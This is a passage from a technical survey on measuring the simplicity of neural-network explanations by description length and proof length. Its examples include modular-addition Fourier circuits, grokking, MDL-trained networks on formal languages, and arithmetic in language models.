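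Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a narrower kind of guarantee for models with up to 2 billion parameters. They bound how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can depart from the layer it replaces, within a region around a sentence that covers versions with synonyms. Retraining an autoencoder for GPT-2 to lower this bound reduced it by about 90%. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that the feature would survive a change of synonyms. Part of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced by a synonym. Their verification methods don't yet scale to a whole model, so each guarantee applies to one layer in the region around one sentence.

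These results support ARC's prediction so far. By late 2026, proofs had given useful accuracy guarantees for whole networks only on small algorithmic tasks.

### What running time measures that bits do not

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the computational efficiency of a proof as a measure of the explanation's simplicity. This measure can rank explanations quite differently from description length. The max-of-four network's weights take far fewer bits to describe than its lookup table, but they don't shorten the proof, because anyone who has only the weights must still run the network on every input. For the same reason, proof length also excludes short programs that repeat a network's whole training.

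A longer description can also allow a shorter proof, so an explanation that needs more bits can be better by this measure. Gross told Filan that the aim is to compress the record of running the network on all its inputs, not the network itself. Replacing a dense layer with a much wider one, in which only a few neurons are active at a time, adds weights but reduces the work for each input.

The length of a proof does not include the time spent finding it or studying the network. A crosscoder may take a lot of computation to train, but the proof includes only the work of checking its output. This is reasonable for a measure of how good an explanation is, though it means that a short proof may take a great deal of time and computation to find.

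The two measures also treat errors differently. The cubic proof leaves 4.7% of inputs without a guarantee. A reader who relied only on the guarantee would need to be given the network's answers for about 787,000 inputs, which take 4.7 million bits at 6 bits each. Someone who predicted the largest number every time would need only about 237,000 bits of corrections. Wrong answers count against an explanation under both measures, but answers that it gets right without a guarantee count against it only under the proof measure. A proof can therefore give a loose bound even when the explanation predicts the network almost perfectly.

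## Measuring how the explanation grows as the input range widens

Gross and colleagues' cubic proof grew far more slowly than the number of inputs it covered. An investigator can look for the same pattern in description length by plotting a growth curve of the explanation's length against the size of the input range, with the error held fixed. Comparing the explanation with a lookup table shows how much shorter it is on one range. The growth curve shows whether covering more inputs makes the explanation longer, which is more direct evidence of whether the network follows a general rule.

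### Drawing the curve

The investigator chooses a series of ranges, each several times as wide as the last, because different kinds of growth look alike over a narrow span. The investigator keeps the reference language, the type of output and the error limit the same throughout. For each range, the investigator searches for the shortest explanation that meets the error limit and records its length beside that of the lookup table. The investigator records the bits that correct the remaining errors separately, because including them in the explanation's length would eventually hide the growth of the explanation itself.

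For a task with two whole numbers below N, the main kinds of growth differ in what happens when N doubles.

| Growth | Effect of doubling N | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | No change | One procedure that never mentions the range |
| Logarithmic | Adds a fixed number of bits | One procedure, plus a few numbers that get larger or more precise |
| Linear | Doubles the length | A separate entry for each number or band of numbers |
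| Table-like (N² log N) | Slightly more than quadruples the length | A separate entry for each pair of numbers |

To see how length grows with N, the investigator can plot length against the logarithm of N, which gives a straight line if the growth is logarithmic. If length grows in proportion to a power of N, plotting the logarithm of length against the logarithm of N gives a straight line whose slope is the power.

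*Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) offers some theoretical support for expecting logarithmic growth from a general rule. It shows that for a short program that runs on inputs up to N, some neural network encodes the program within a limited description length. For a fixed program, this limit grows only with the logarithm of a bound on the numbers involved. The result shows that such a network exists, but not that training finds it.

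The other growth patterns can also be misread. Growth may be linear only because the network receives each number as a separate symbol, as the max-of-four networks do. Table-like growth doesn't always mean that the network stores a table, because the description of heuristics for pairs of bands grows almost as fast. A restricted language can also make the description of a simple rule, such as parity, grow exponentially.

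### Training new networks or testing one network further

An investigator can widen the input range in two ways, which measure different things. The first is to train a new network for each range. The resulting curve shows what kind of solution the training method finds as the task gets bigger. It doesn't show how any of these networks would behave outside the range it was trained on, and two neighbouring points on the curve may come from networks that work quite differently.

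The second way is to keep one network and explain its answers on wider and wider ranges, including inputs beyond its training data. This tests how far the network's procedure extends. But the weights determine every output, so the explanation never has to be much longer than a description of the weights. Its length therefore levels off eventually for every network, even one that has only stored a table.

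Suppose two networks read numbers digit by digit, and each has 10,000 weights of 16 bits, or 160,000 bits per network. One adds by carrying, while the other has stored the sums of all pairs of numbers below 100 and gets every other sum wrong.

| Numbers below | Carrying network: explanation | Carrying network: correct sums | Storing network: explanation | Storing network: correct sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
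| 100 | 2,440 bits | 100% | 76,000 bits | 100% |
| 1,000 | 2,447 bits | 100% | at most about 160,000 bits | 1% |
| 10,000 | 2,454 bits | 100% | at most about 160,000 bits | 0.01% |

Both curves are nearly flat between 1,000 and 10,000, but by then the second network has stopped adding. The explanation's error doesn't show this difference, because the explanation has to predict the network's outputs equally well in every row. So the investigator also has to report how often the network gets the task right.

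The second experiment doesn't work in this form for modular addition, because a network that adds modulo 113 has symbols only for the numbers 0 to 112, and its input range already contains every pair. A larger modulus also changes the right answers (60 + 60 is 7 modulo 113 but 6 modulo 114). The evidence on how explanations grow with the modulus therefore comes from separate networks trained for each modulus.

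### Adding by rotation

Modular addition works like a clock face. If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly round a circle, each number a has the angle 2πa/113. Turning by the angle for a and then by the angle for b gives the angle for a + b, and a total of 113 or more wraps round. A network can multiply all the angles by a whole number k, called the frequency, so that consecutive numbers are k places apart on the circle.

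In the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues describe, the network first converts a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles at several frequencies. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. For each possible answer c, the output layer then calculates

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

and adds up the results for the different frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

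One frequency would be enough if the network could calculate perfectly. But at k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the numbers on either side of it score 0.9985, so a small error could change the answer. Nanda and colleagues' main network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, which is 16 places away, scores only about 2.6, because wrong answers that score nearly as high as the right one at some frequencies score much lower at others.

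A sum of these five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing the five frequencies reduces performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improves it.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) corrected the middle step. They examined networks that add modulo 59, including ones that earlier researchers thought combined the two angles directly. They found that the first layer of neurons instead receives the sum of the two points on the circle, treated as arrows from the centre. The summed arrow points halfway between a and b, and it is longer when a and b are closer together. The strength of the signal at each frequency therefore depends on the distance between the two inputs as well as on their sum. The researchers conclude that direct angle addition, though possible in theory,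 doesn't arise naturally in these networks. The correction changes the explanation's instructions but adds nothing that grows with the modulus.

### How many frequencies a network uses

The list of frequencies can grow with the modulus n, however. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the growth depends on the architecture. A modulus n has about n/2 different frequencies, because k and n − k give the same cosines. Networks with one hidden layer use all of them if they receive one-hot inputs, in which each number switches on its own input line. If the network has a trainable embedding, which lets it learn its own representation of each number, or more than one hidden layer, the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of n.

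The evidence for the first pattern comes from theory and from experiments on fairly small moduli. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives explicit weights that solve the task with the full set of frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that at modulus 23, the 512 neurons of a one-hot network covered all 11 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues compared architectures on moduli from 59 to 66. For the logarithmic pattern, they tested networks without attention on moduli from 3 to 4,999 and transformers on moduli from 7 to 4,013, and logarithmic curves fitted the counts very well. They don't know why a trainable embedding or an extra layer makes this much difference.

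They do have an argument for why a logarithmic number is enough. A wrong answer can compete with the right one only if it is close to it on the circle at nearly every frequency. If the frequencies are random, each additional one multiplies the chance of this by some fraction, so the chance falls exponentially, while the number of wrong answers grows only in proportion to n. Let m be the number of frequencies. The right answer then scores m, and McCracken and colleagues' theorem gives a condition under which, with probability at least ρ, it beats every wrong answer by more than δm:

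m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

For a lead of 10% of the maximum score (δ = 0.1) and a probability of one half (ρ = 0.5), the second term in the numerator is zero and the denominator is 2.447. The condition becomes m > 0.817 ln n. At n = 100 the right-hand side is 3.76, so 4 frequencies suffice. At n = 10,000 it is 7.53, so 8 suffice, and at n = 1,000,000 it is 11.29, so 12 suffice.

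McCracken and colleagues call the model a heuristic. Its derivation replaces the cosine with a simpler curve and assumes that all frequencies contribute equally. They note that it isn't clear which values of δ and ρ best describe real networks. With δ at about 0.156, the condition becomes m > ln n. For moduli 89 and 91, ln n is about 4.5, which matches the number they found in trained networks.

### From frequencies to bits, and from frequencies to neurons

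The number of frequencies grows with log n, and identifying each one among n/2 possibilities takes log₂(n/2) bits, so the length of the list grows as (log n)². The list takes 23 bits at n = 100 and 227 bits at n = 1,000,000. Over the same range, the lookup table grows as n² log n, from 66,000 bits to 20 trillion.

| Modulus n | Frequencies, from the theorem | Bits to list them | Frequencies in a one-hot network | Neurons, at 8 per unit of n | Bits to list the neurons | Lookup table (bits) |
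|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 23 | 50 | 800 | 21,000 | 66,000 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 98 | 5,000 | 80,000 | 2.2 million | 1.3 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 12 | 227 | 500,000 | 8 million | 220 million | 20 trillion |

Measured in bits, the one-hot network's list of frequencies is shorter than the other network's. "Use every frequency equally" specifies the whole list and doesn't get longer as n grows, whereas the other network's list has to specify which 12 frequencies it uses. Counting frequencies instead makes the one-hot network look much worse, because it uses half a million of them at a modulus of one million.

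If a network used only one frequency, its explanation would still grow with the modulus n, even though the number of frequencies stayed constant. The gap between the two best scores would be about 20/n², or 0.0000002 when n is 10,000, so the calculation would need about two more bits of precision each time n doubled. McCracken and colleagues rarely saw single-frequency solutions.

Counting neurons gives another result. McCracken and colleagues gave their networks without attention 8n neurons. In their model, each neuron has a frequency, two phases (its starting angles for a and b) and a strength. At 8 bits for each phase and strength, a list of the neurons is almost a third as long as the lookup table at n = 100. The list grows slightly faster than n, a rate that in the earlier table would suggest a separate entry for each number.

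Whether the explanation has to list the neurons depends on how regular they are. In the networks that He and colleagues studied, neurons sharing a frequency had nearly evenly spaced phases and nearly equal strengths, which lets their errors cancel. A short rule can then replace the list, as in the integral that Yip and colleagues used for their proofs. However, McCracken and colleagues saw phases in a neat grid only about half the time. In other groups of neurons the phases looked random, so an exact explanation might have to list them.

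The number of neurons is also partly the researchers' choice. Nobody knows how many each frequency needs, and McCracken and colleagues leave the question open. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that for an odd prime modulus and any chosen frequencies, a network whose neurons have random phases becomes almost certain to give the right answer as the number of neurons increases. A network can therefore make up for having few frequencies with more neurons.

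The type of neuron also matters when the range widens in another way, from adding two numbers to adding many. According to *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), 2^(2j−1) × (p − 1)/2 neurons are enough for one kind of network to learn to add j numbers modulo p using every frequency. At modulus 113, this is 448 neurons for two numbers and 7,168 for four, though far fewer may be enough.

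Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, prove that two neurons that apply a sine to their input are enough for sums of any length. One can supply the sine of the total angle and the other its cosine. With ReLU neurons, the number of neurons has to grow at least in proportion to the length once the sums are long. Adding 10,000 numbers modulo 113 takes at least 86 ReLU neurons. An explanation measured by neuron count would therefore grow with the length of the sum for the ReLU network but not for the sine network, even though both compute the same rule.

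Huang and Li also test fixed networks on longer sums, which is possible because longer sums use the same symbols. Sine networks remained almost perfectly accurate on sums far longer than those in training, while the accuracy of ReLU networks fell to chance. For the ReLU networks in the theory, which have no bias terms, they prove that no single set of weights can give exact answers at two lengths unless the lengths leave the same remainder when divided by p. So in this case the growing neuron count did reflect a limit on the generality of ReLU networks.

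### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

Growth curves may also help explain why training finds a general algorithm. Nanda and colleagues' network showed grokking, a long delay between fitting the training examples and answering new ones correctly. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) attribute this delay to competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit. The generalizing circuit forms more slowly but is more efficient, meaning it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Weight decay, a part of training that penalizes large weights, then gradually shifts the network toward the generalizing circuit.

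The theory depends on how large each circuit's weights must be as the dataset grows. A memorizing circuit needs larger weights because it has to store each additional training example. A generalizing circuit already gives the right answer to the new example, so it doesn't have to change. Memorizing takes smaller weights than generalizing when there are very few examples and larger weights when there are many, so there should be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient.

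Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. They trained networks on random labels to get pure memorization, and on large datasets to get almost pure generalization, which they confirmed by checking that over 95% of the size of the output came from sines and cosines. To give equally confident answers, the memorizing networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while the generalizing networks needed weights of the same size. The size needed also varied considerably with the random starting weights, and a few memorizing networks needed smaller weights than the generalizing ones.

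The theory also predicts that generalization can be reversed. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs until they were perfectly accurate, then continued training on only some of the pairs. When the smaller dataset was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining pairs collapsed, which they call ungrokking. The change was sharp, and the strength of weight decay did not affect the final accuracy, as they had predicted. They found the same pattern on many of the other tasks they tried.

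Near the critical size, a network might also end up with a mixture of both circuits and generalize only partly. The theory allows this but doesn't require it. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six finished with intermediate accuracy, including one that reached 83%.

These measurements are of weight size rather than description length, so the two measures may put the crossover at different dataset sizes. If a rule for addition modulo 113 takes 500 bits, it is shorter than a list of answers once the list has more than 73 entries, but the critical dataset size in the experiments was far larger. The experiments support the idea that the weight size needed to store answers grows with the dataset while the weight size needed for a rule does not, but they don't show that training minimises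 description length.

Varma et al. consider the reliance on weight decay the theory's biggest limitation, because other researchers have seen grokking without it. They suspect that some other effect of training also favours efficient circuits. He et al. also give weight decay a central role, but divide grokking into memorization and two later stages, in which weight decay removes leftover noise and sharpens the frequencies.

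In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) put more emphasis on speed. They trained transformers of many sizes on modular division, using half the pairs for each prime modulus, and separately measured how long networks of the same sizes took to memorize equally large sets of random labels. Small networks generalized without delay, even when they had the capacity to memorize the training answers. Grokking began at roughly the size where memorizing became faster than generalizing. Across ten primes, the sizes predicted from this crossover ranked almost identically to the observed ones (correlation 0.988), but grokking typically began about a third below the predicted size.

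Their fitted curves also implied that no network size would grok consistently above a modulus of about 168. Some sizes still grokked consistently at 173, 181 and 191, but none did at 193, 197 or 199. These results add to the efficiency theory more than they contradict it. Varma and colleagues already assumed that the generalizing circuit forms more slowly, and Song and Ye show that this depends on network size.

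Song and Ye also estimated that their networks could store about 0.785 bits of random information per weight. At modulus 113, the training answers take about 43,000 bits to store, which would need about 55,000 weights. The smallest networks that got nearly all the answers right, both in training and on new pairs, were slightly smaller. They were probably too small to store the training answers as a list, so they must have used a more compact method. But the difference in size is too small to show how much more compact the method was, or whether its description length grew logarithmically with the modulus.

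### Too few ranges, unequal effort and saturation

Logarithmic growth is hard to distinguish from growth in proportion to a small power of n. The theorem's formula gives 3.76 frequencies at n = 100 and 5.64 at n = 1,000. A curve proportional to n^0.176 passes through the same two points, and halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, the two curves differ by less than a tenth of a frequency. At 4,999, the largest modulus in McCracken and colleagues' experiments, the logarithmic curve gives 7.0 and the power curve 7.5. The curves clearly separate only at much larger moduli, reaching 11.3 and about 19 at one million. A logarithmic curve that fits well is therefore weak evidence against a small power, though here the theory also supports logarithmic growth.

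Changes in training can easily produce differences of this size. As the modulus rose from 3 to 4,999, McCracken and colleagues reduced the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.0001 and the weight decay from 0.005 to 0.0000005, and increased the number of neurons from 24 to about 40,000. These changes may be necessary to train the networks at all, but wider and deeper networks use fewer frequencies, so part of the curve's shape could come from the settings. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), a different learning rule spread a network's reliance over more frequencies at modulus 31. To check for this, an investigator can train networks with several settings at each modulus and draw a separate curve for each setting.

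Unequal effort also distorts the curve. If a researcher spends a month on the smallest network and a day on the largest, the explanation may appear to grow only because the search for a shorter one stopped too soon at the wide end of the input range.

For a fixed network, an explanation that predicts every output on a wide range also works on any narrower range inside it. The shortest explanation for the narrow range can therefore be longer than the shortest one for the wide range by at most the few bits needed to state the new limit. If the measured length falls by more than that as the range widens, the investigator has missed a shorter explanation for the narrow range and should use the wide-range explanation there too. This check doesn't work across separately trained networks, so the best an investigator can do is apply the same search method and stopping rule to each.

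The explanation's length can saturate at either end of the curve. A fixed network's weights limit it at the wide end, as they did for the network that stored sums, and the task limits it at the narrow end. There are only three frequencies at modulus 7 and one at modulus 3, so a network that uses every frequency can look identical to one that uses a logarithmic number. The investigator should leave out such small moduli because they widen the range of the fit without helping to distinguish the two patterns.

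## Testing the measure on networks whose correct rule is known

For most trained networks, nobody can check whether a short description captures the general rule, because nobody knows the rule. When Yang and colleagues compared description length with performance on CIFAR images, they could test on new images but had no correct procedure for recognising a cat to compare against. Formal languages avoid this problem because each is a set of strings defined by an exact rule. Researchers can build a network that follows the rule, measure its length in bits, and see whether a shorter network fits the same data.

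These tests measure the network itself instead of a separate explanation. The difference matters less than usual because these networks have so few parts that a list of their weights is almost an explanation.

### Writing a network down in bits

Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks to minimise the length of a two-part code, with the network as the hypothesis. Each network reads a string one symbol at a time and gives a probability for each possible next symbol. The length of the data part is the number of bits needed to encode the training strings with these probabilities.

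The code for the network gives the number of units and then describes each unit's activation function, bias and outgoing connections. An activation function is the operation a unit applies to its total input. The code uses 0 bits for passing the input on unchanged, 2 for squaring it, 4 for replacing negative values with zero, and 8 for a step from 0 to 1. For each connection, it specifies a target, a weight, and one bit to show whether the connection acts immediately or at the next time step.

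Weights are fractions. A whole number with b binary digits takes 2b + 1 bits: b ones, a zero, and then the digits. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so its code is 1110101. The weight +2/5 takes 1 bit for the sign, 5 bits for the numerator and 7 bits for the denominator, for a total of 13 bits.

This score doesn't change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent, the usual training method, can't minimise it. Lan and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with better scores. They ran it on 125,000 networks for 25,000 generations.

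### A network that counts

The language aⁿbⁿ contains ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. A network has to count the a's to predict where a string ends. The search found a network with one hidden unit, which adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b. Its values on aaabbb are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0.

During the a's, the output units give a score of 7/3 to another a and 1 to a b. Dividing by the total turns these into probabilities of 70% and 30%, which match the process that generated the strings. Once the b's begin, the score for a is negative and counts as zero, while the score for b stays at 1 until the counter reaches 0. The end-of-string symbol always scores about 0.0000003, which is negligible until every other score is zero, when it gets all the probability.

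These steps are the same for every n, so Lan and colleagues could prove that the probabilities are correct to within one in a million on strings of any length.

The largest n among the 500 training strings was 22, and the test used the next thousand values of n. The network correctly predicted every symbol that the rule determines. The best of 84 configurations of standard recurrent networks scored 99.8%. A network that never predicted the end of a string would score about the same, because the average test string has hundreds of predictable b's and only one end.

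The search also found a network that adds binary numbers, using 400 training pairs of numbers no larger than 20. The network follows the schoolbook carrying procedure in base two. One unit adds the two current digits and the carry. Another halves this total and rounds down to get the next carry, and the output is the total minus twice the new carry. For 11 + 01 (3 + 1), the totals are 2, 2 and 1, so the output digits from right to left are 0, 0 and 1, which make 100. The network was right on all 62,500 test pairs, compared with 79.4% accuracy for the best standard network, and a proof shows that it is correct for numbers of any length.

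To isolate the effect of the objective, Lan and colleagues repeated the aⁿbⁿ search with parts of the score removed. Minimising only the network's length gave a network with no connections. Minimising only the encoded length of the data gave one with 126 hidden units and 299 connections, which assigned zero probability to symbols that occurred in the test strings. Minimising the full score gave a network with 1 hidden unit and 7 connections.

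### Why small or sparse weights are not enough

Ordinary training often includes a penalty on the size of the weights. The L1 penalty adds up their absolute values and tends to set many of them to zero, while the L2 penalty adds up their squares. Both penalties are lower for a weight of 0.02234 than for one of 0.1. But 0.1 has the shorter description, because writing it as 1/10 takes 13 bits, while writing 0.02234 as 1,117/50,000 takes 57.

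Exact values matter for counting. Suppose a penalty shrinks the counter's step for each a from 1 to 0.99, while each b still subtracts 1. The network remains correct up to n = 99, so training strings with n up to 22 don't reveal the error. At n = 100, the counter reaches zero one b too early. Encoding the weight 0.99 takes 31 bits and encoding 1 takes 7, so the exact counter has the shorter description. Both networks are equally sparse because they have the same connections. Sparsity also doesn't limit how much information each weight holds, and in principle a single nonzero weight could store a whole dataset.

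Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, found a similar fault in a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common type of recurrent network. They built an LSTM by hand that handles aⁿbⁿ for every n, and trained networks of the same size in 3,360 configurations. The best trained network, selected by its performance on strings with n from 22 to 71, was correct up to n = 72 but failed at 73 because it gradually lost a small part of its count.

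The hand-built LSTM uses weights of 127 to force its internal gates fully open or shut, so penalties on weight size raise its score sharply (lower is better). At the weakest L1 setting, the best score at or near the hand-built network was 250, against 16.7 for the trained one. With L2 the scores were 37,200 and 42. Under MDL the hand-built network scored better, at about 3,920 against 5,880. Both networks fitted the training data almost equally well, so the MDL difference comes from the bits needed for the weights.

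However, Lan and colleagues partly tuned the hand-built network to the measure, choosing 127 instead of 128 because it takes fewer bits in their code. They also scored points around each network in two random directions and found that the hand-built LSTM had the lowest score only under MDL. This is weak evidence, because a random step turns zeros and whole numbers into long fractions, so almost any network with hand-set weights, right or wrong, would look like a minimum under MDL.

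### Starting from a perfect network

A more direct test is to start with a perfect network and see whether training keeps it. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* for six languages: aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, matched brackets of one type, matched brackets of two types, nested additions such as ((1+1)+1), and a toy version of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep".

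They put a perfect network into the genetic algorithm's population and ran the search with each objective. When the objective had no penalty, they capped the network's length at about three times the perfect network's. Each cell below gives the final network's length and how many more bits it used to encode the test strings than the theoretical minimum.

| Language | Perfect network | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
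|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 bits | 139 bits, 0.1% | 460 bits, 0.2% | 600 bits, 11.4% | 430 bits, 13.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 bits | 241 bits, 0.0% | 366 bits, 0.1% | 602 bits, 3.2% | 736 bits, 0.6% |
| Brackets, one type | 113 bits | 113 bits, 0.1% | 753 bits, 7.5% | 1,140 bits, 10.7% | 353 bits, 15.1% |
| Brackets, two types | 579 bits | 327 bits, 2.0% | 1,629 bits, 16.1% | 2,248 bits, 21.3% | 1,757 bits, 12.5% |
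| Nested additions | 967 bits | 431 bits, −0.4% | 1,268 bits, 1.0% | 1,200 bits, 1.4% | 3,004 bits, 7.0% |
| Toy English | 870 bits | 414 bits, 2.0% | 1,215 bits, 12.6% | 1,330 bits, 21.0% | 2,625 bits, 39.4% |

The aⁿbⁿ row shows why the objectives favor different networks. The L1 network is 321 bits longer than the perfect one and saves only 34 bits on the 500 training strings, by fitting accidents of the sample. MDL therefore scores the L1 network worse, but the L1 objective doesn't include the 321 bits.

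MDL's success on the first three languages is unsurprising because earlier MDL searches had produced the perfect networks for them. The other three languages are a stronger test because people built their networks by hand. MDL shortened all three of these networks by at least 40%, and the shorter network for toy English gave zero probability to a symbol that occurred in the test.

For brackets of two types, when only the weights could change, MDL gave a 490-bit network that fitted as well as the hand-built one. The 327-bit network is 163 bits shorter and needs only about 9 more bits to encode the training strings, so its total is lower even though it is less accurate. If those extra bits grow in proportion to the data, the accurate network would have the lower total only with more than about 9,000 training strings. Earlier results from Lan and colleagues fit this estimate. With 20,000 strings,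 their hand-built bracket network had a total of 147,804 bits, compared with 148,497 for the best network the search found. The general rule therefore scored better on the objective, but the search did not find it.

The test scores also depend little on long strings, because Abudy and colleagues weight each string by its probability. For aⁿbⁿ, strings with n above 22 make up 0.04% of the total weight, and the bracket tests stop at 10 symbols. A small gap therefore shows mainly that the network handles common strings well. The proofs for the earlier networks are much better evidence of generality. The larger gaps also depend partly on an arbitrary choice. A symbol with zero probability would take infinitely many bits, so Abudy and colleagues cap the number at about 33.

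With a fixed architecture, the L1 and L2 penalties did almost no harm on aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, where every gap was 0.2% or less. On toy English, the gap was 12.7% with L1 and 39.3% with L2, compared with 0.8% for MDL. Gradient descent with either penalty also moved the networks away from perfect solutions on the three languages where it could run, though usually not far. The largest change was on brackets of one type, where the gap rose from 0.8% to 5.0% under L1. These runs used one random seed and one penalty strength, so a weaker penalty might do less harm.

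Gradient descent also increased the length of that bracket network's weights from 148 bits to about 5,000. Much of the increase may come from spurious precision. A weight of 1 takes 7 bits, but changing it to 1.0003 raises that to 59, even if the network behaves almost identically. Rounding the weights before counting their bits would avoid this.

MDL has also passed a test with a different architecture and code. A Hopfield network stores patterns and responds to an input with a stored pattern that resembles it. In *Minimum Description Length Hopfield Networks*, Abudy, Lan and colleagues (2023) trained such networks on noisy copies of 9 × 9 images of digits. In their simplest code, each stored pattern takes 81 bits and correcting one pixel takes 7, so an extra pattern shortens the description only if it saves at least 12 corrections. Networks trained with MDL usually stored one nearly clean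 pattern per digit, while networks with unlimited memory stored the noisy copies. The number of patterns was less accurate when there were many very noisy copies, some of which looked more like a different digit.

### The theorem on short programs

These experiments cover only a few tasks, but *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* proves a result for every short program in a simple language with whole-number variables, loops, comparisons, addition and "if" statements. Each basic statement becomes one or two layers of a network. A loop becomes many copies of the same layers, which take few bits to describe because the code has a symbol for repetition. For a program with L statements, V variables and no value above B, the logarithmic limit from the previous section is a constant times L³V² log B.

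The theorem then shows that the shortest network that fits enough examples will probably be right on most new ones. The number of short networks is limited, growing at most exponentially with the length allowed. A network that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs has a chance of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of fitting n random examples. With enough examples, probably none of the short but inaccurate networks fits them all. The shortest network that fits is at most as long as the one that encodes the program, so it is one of these short networks and is probably accurate.

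Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give a standard form of this bound with explicit constants. If the true rule takes K bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ the shortest rule that fits n examples has an error rate of at most

(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For a 139-bit rule and 10,000 examples, this guarantees an error rate of at most about 1% with 95% confidence.

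The main example for neural networks is testing whether a number up to N is prime. The program multiplies every pair of numbers from 2 upwards and checks whether any product equals the input. It has 11 statements and 9 variables, and its values can reach N². By the theorem, the shortest network that fits n random examples has an error rate of at most a constant times (ln N)/n. Always answering "not prime" is wrong about once in ln N cases, so the network is more accurate than that once n is much larger than (ln N)².

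That constant includes L³V², which is 107,811 here, and another factor whose value the theorem doesn't specify. If that factor is 1, guaranteeing an error rate of 1% takes about 300 million examples when N is one million, far more than there are numbers in the range. When N is a trillion, it takes about 600 million, or 0.06% of the range. So the theorem shows how slowly the number of examples has to grow with N, but it is of little use for small ranges.

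The main theorem assumes that every training label is correct and that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. An extension allows some wrong labels, but the error rate rises with their number. The learner also has to find the shortest network, and the only method the theorem provides is brute-force search. The result does not cover gradient descent or inputs longer than those in training.

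The shortest network also does not have to carry out the original program. If every number in the sample were composite, the shortest network would answer "not prime" every time. Yang, Li and colleagues show that this problem can persist even when a learner is perfectly accurate on the training distribution. For example, if the result of an intermediate step always equals the final answer in training, a network that copies that result may be shorter than one that works out the answer, but it will be wrong when the two differ.

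### Calibrating the measure

Searching for short networks takes a lot of computation even at this scale. Each genetic search by Abudy and colleagues used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, for networks of at most a few thousand bits. They also let the search use special operations because the perfect networks used them. For example, the hand-built network for two types of brackets stores the open brackets as digits of a base-3 number and reads the latest one by taking the remainder after division by 3, so the search could use that remainder operation as a building block. The comparison between objectives is fair because they all had the same building blocks, but the perfect networks might be much longer if someone who didn't know the answers had chosen those building blocks.

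Networks with known rules are still useful for diagnosing why a measurement failed. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) built a network for parity using ALTA, a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights. They measured it with a variational code, which takes few bits when the weights cluster around a few values. The compiled weights took 870 bits, and the network was right on every test string, including those outside the training range. Training from random weights with the same objective produced a network whose weights took 2.8 million bits. It fitted the training strings but was right on only 60.4% of those outside the range.

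Without the compiled network, an investigator might have concluded that no transformer computes parity with a short description. The comparison shows that the general solution scores much better on the objective, but the search failed to find it. A network that fails on longer inputs can also score better than the known solution, as happened with two types of brackets and 500 strings. The investigator then needs more data, a wider input range or a different code, because a better search won't help.

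Before measuring an unknown network that adds numbers, an investigator could test the measure on a calibration set of networks whose rules are known. The set might contain one network that carries digits, one that combines heuristics and one that stores a table. A colleague would reorder the neurons, rescale the weights and add a little noise, because neat rows of zeros and whole numbers could reveal each network's rule. The investigator would then measure each network without knowing which was which, using the same language, error allowance and amount of effort planned for the unknown one.

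If the carrying procedure takes 2,440 bits but the investigator's best explanation of the carrying network takes 20,000, then a 20,000-bit explanation of the unknown network would be no evidence against carrying. If the explanation of the table network is far shorter than its table, the investigator has probably described the function the network computes and missed its mechanism. Compiled networks are tidier than trained ones, so the set should also include trained networks that researchers already understand well, such as those that find the largest of four numbers.

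## Applying the measure to arithmetic in language models

Researchers disagree about how language models add, which makes addition a useful test of the measure. Studies of closely related models have described a bag of heuristics, a rotation method like the one in modular-addition networks, and two parallel estimates, one of the answer's size and one of its last digit. These explanations can't be checked against a known rule, unlike those of the networks for formal languages.

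### What the heuristics explanation contains

Nikankin and colleagues first found the parts of Llama3-8B that matter for arithmetic. One at a time, they replaced each component's output with its output on a different prompt, and measured how much the probabilities of the two prompts' answers changed. For addition, the resulting circuit has six attention heads and all the MLP layers. The most important heads copy the operands and the operator to the last position in the prompt, where MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer.

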